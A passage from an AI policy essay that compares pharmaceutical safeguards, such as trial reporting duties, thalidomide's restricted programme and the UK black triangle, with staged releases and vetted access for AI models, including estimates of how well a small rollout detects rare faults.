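Outsiders are in a much worse position. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that European law may not cover an internal model of this kind. Ansari cites a legal analysis that finds the EU's AI Act does apply to systems used internally, with narrow exceptions, but adds that nobody has worked out what the duties involve in practice. The Institute for Law & AI wants regulators to interpret the Act's reporting duty in light of its purpose, so that such incidents do not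 go unreported. It warns of underreporting and gives two other examples that came to light later, one from May 2026 involving RubyGems, a software distribution service, and one from June involving an Australian government health portal.

Under drug law, a company that tests an unapproved drug on people must report serious unexpected reactions to the regulator during the trials, before the drug goes on sale. Under a similar rule for AI, a developer's duty to report would begin when its own staff start using a model for real work.

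### Limiting exposure while evidence accrues

If nobody can show in advance that a product is safe, one option is to let fewer people use it at first. The FDA approved thalidomide in 1998 for a painful complication of leprosy, but only through a restricted programme. Doctors and pharmacies had to register, and women who could become pregnant had to use contraception and take regular pregnancy tests. The programme could prevent malformations because the harm was already well understood. It would not have helped in 1957, when nobody knew who needed protection.

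The United Kingdom uses a much gentler measure for harms nobody has identified yet. A black triangle beside a medicine's name marks it as new or being used in a new way, and the regulator encourages doctors and patients to report any suspected reaction to it, however minor. The triangle usually stays for at least five years. It is meant to shorten the time between the first injury and the first report, but it doesn't reduce exposure to the medicine.

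AI developers have two comparable tools. In a staged release, they give a model to a small share of users, or to their own staff, before everyone else. With vetted access, they choose who may use it, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.

| Tool | What it changes | Harms it can contain | Harms it can't contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted drug distribution | Who takes the drug, and on what conditions | Known harms to an identifiable group | Harms nobody has recognised |
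| Black triangle | How readily people report | Unexpected reactions that look unusual | The first injuries; small increases in common illnesses |
| Staged release | How many people use the model at first | Frequent faults that soon become visible | Very rare or slow harms; a catastrophe at the first event |
| Vetted access | Which people use the model | Misuse by people who fail the checks | Misuse by approved users; theft; use of similar models elsewhere |

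A staged release is very effective against common faults. If only 1% of users had received the model in the first example, the fault would have occurred 400 times in four days instead of 40,000. This assumes that the developer would still notice it within four days. If the engineers need a fixed number of complaints to be convinced, a smaller group will take longer to produce them, and just as many people will have had a bad experience by then. In that case, the staged release reduces harm only while the developer investigates and corrects the fault, because fewer people are exposed during that time.

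The small group may not be large enough to reveal rarer faults. A failure that occurs once in 100 million conversations would happen ten times a day after a full release. If only 1% of users had access, the chance of seeing it even once in four days would be about 33%. The developer would probably see nothing, expand access and discover the failure later. A stage that lasts a week also can't reveal slow harms, such as a dependence that takes a year to develop.

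If a single event would be a catastrophe, a staged release makes that event less likely while the stage lasts, but mostly postpones the risk. The delay helps only if someone uses it to gather other evidence or strengthen defences.

Vetted access can provide that time by letting security teams use a model to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have anything similar. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this may help, but only briefly when openly available models are just months behind. They also want the help to reach schools, hospitals and power grids, which often have weak defences and which a programme for large technology companies may leave out.

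Vetting is better at keeping out swindlers than at detecting faults in the model. An approved hospital can still receive bad advice, and a model's record with a few hundred security experts is a poor guide to how it will behave with teenagers. The choice of users may also reflect politics as much as safety. At the G7 summit in June 2026, foreign leaders reportedly discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to guarantee their own access to advanced models, according to Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?*. Such a scheme might give a government access because it is an ally, even if it could not keep the model from being stolen.
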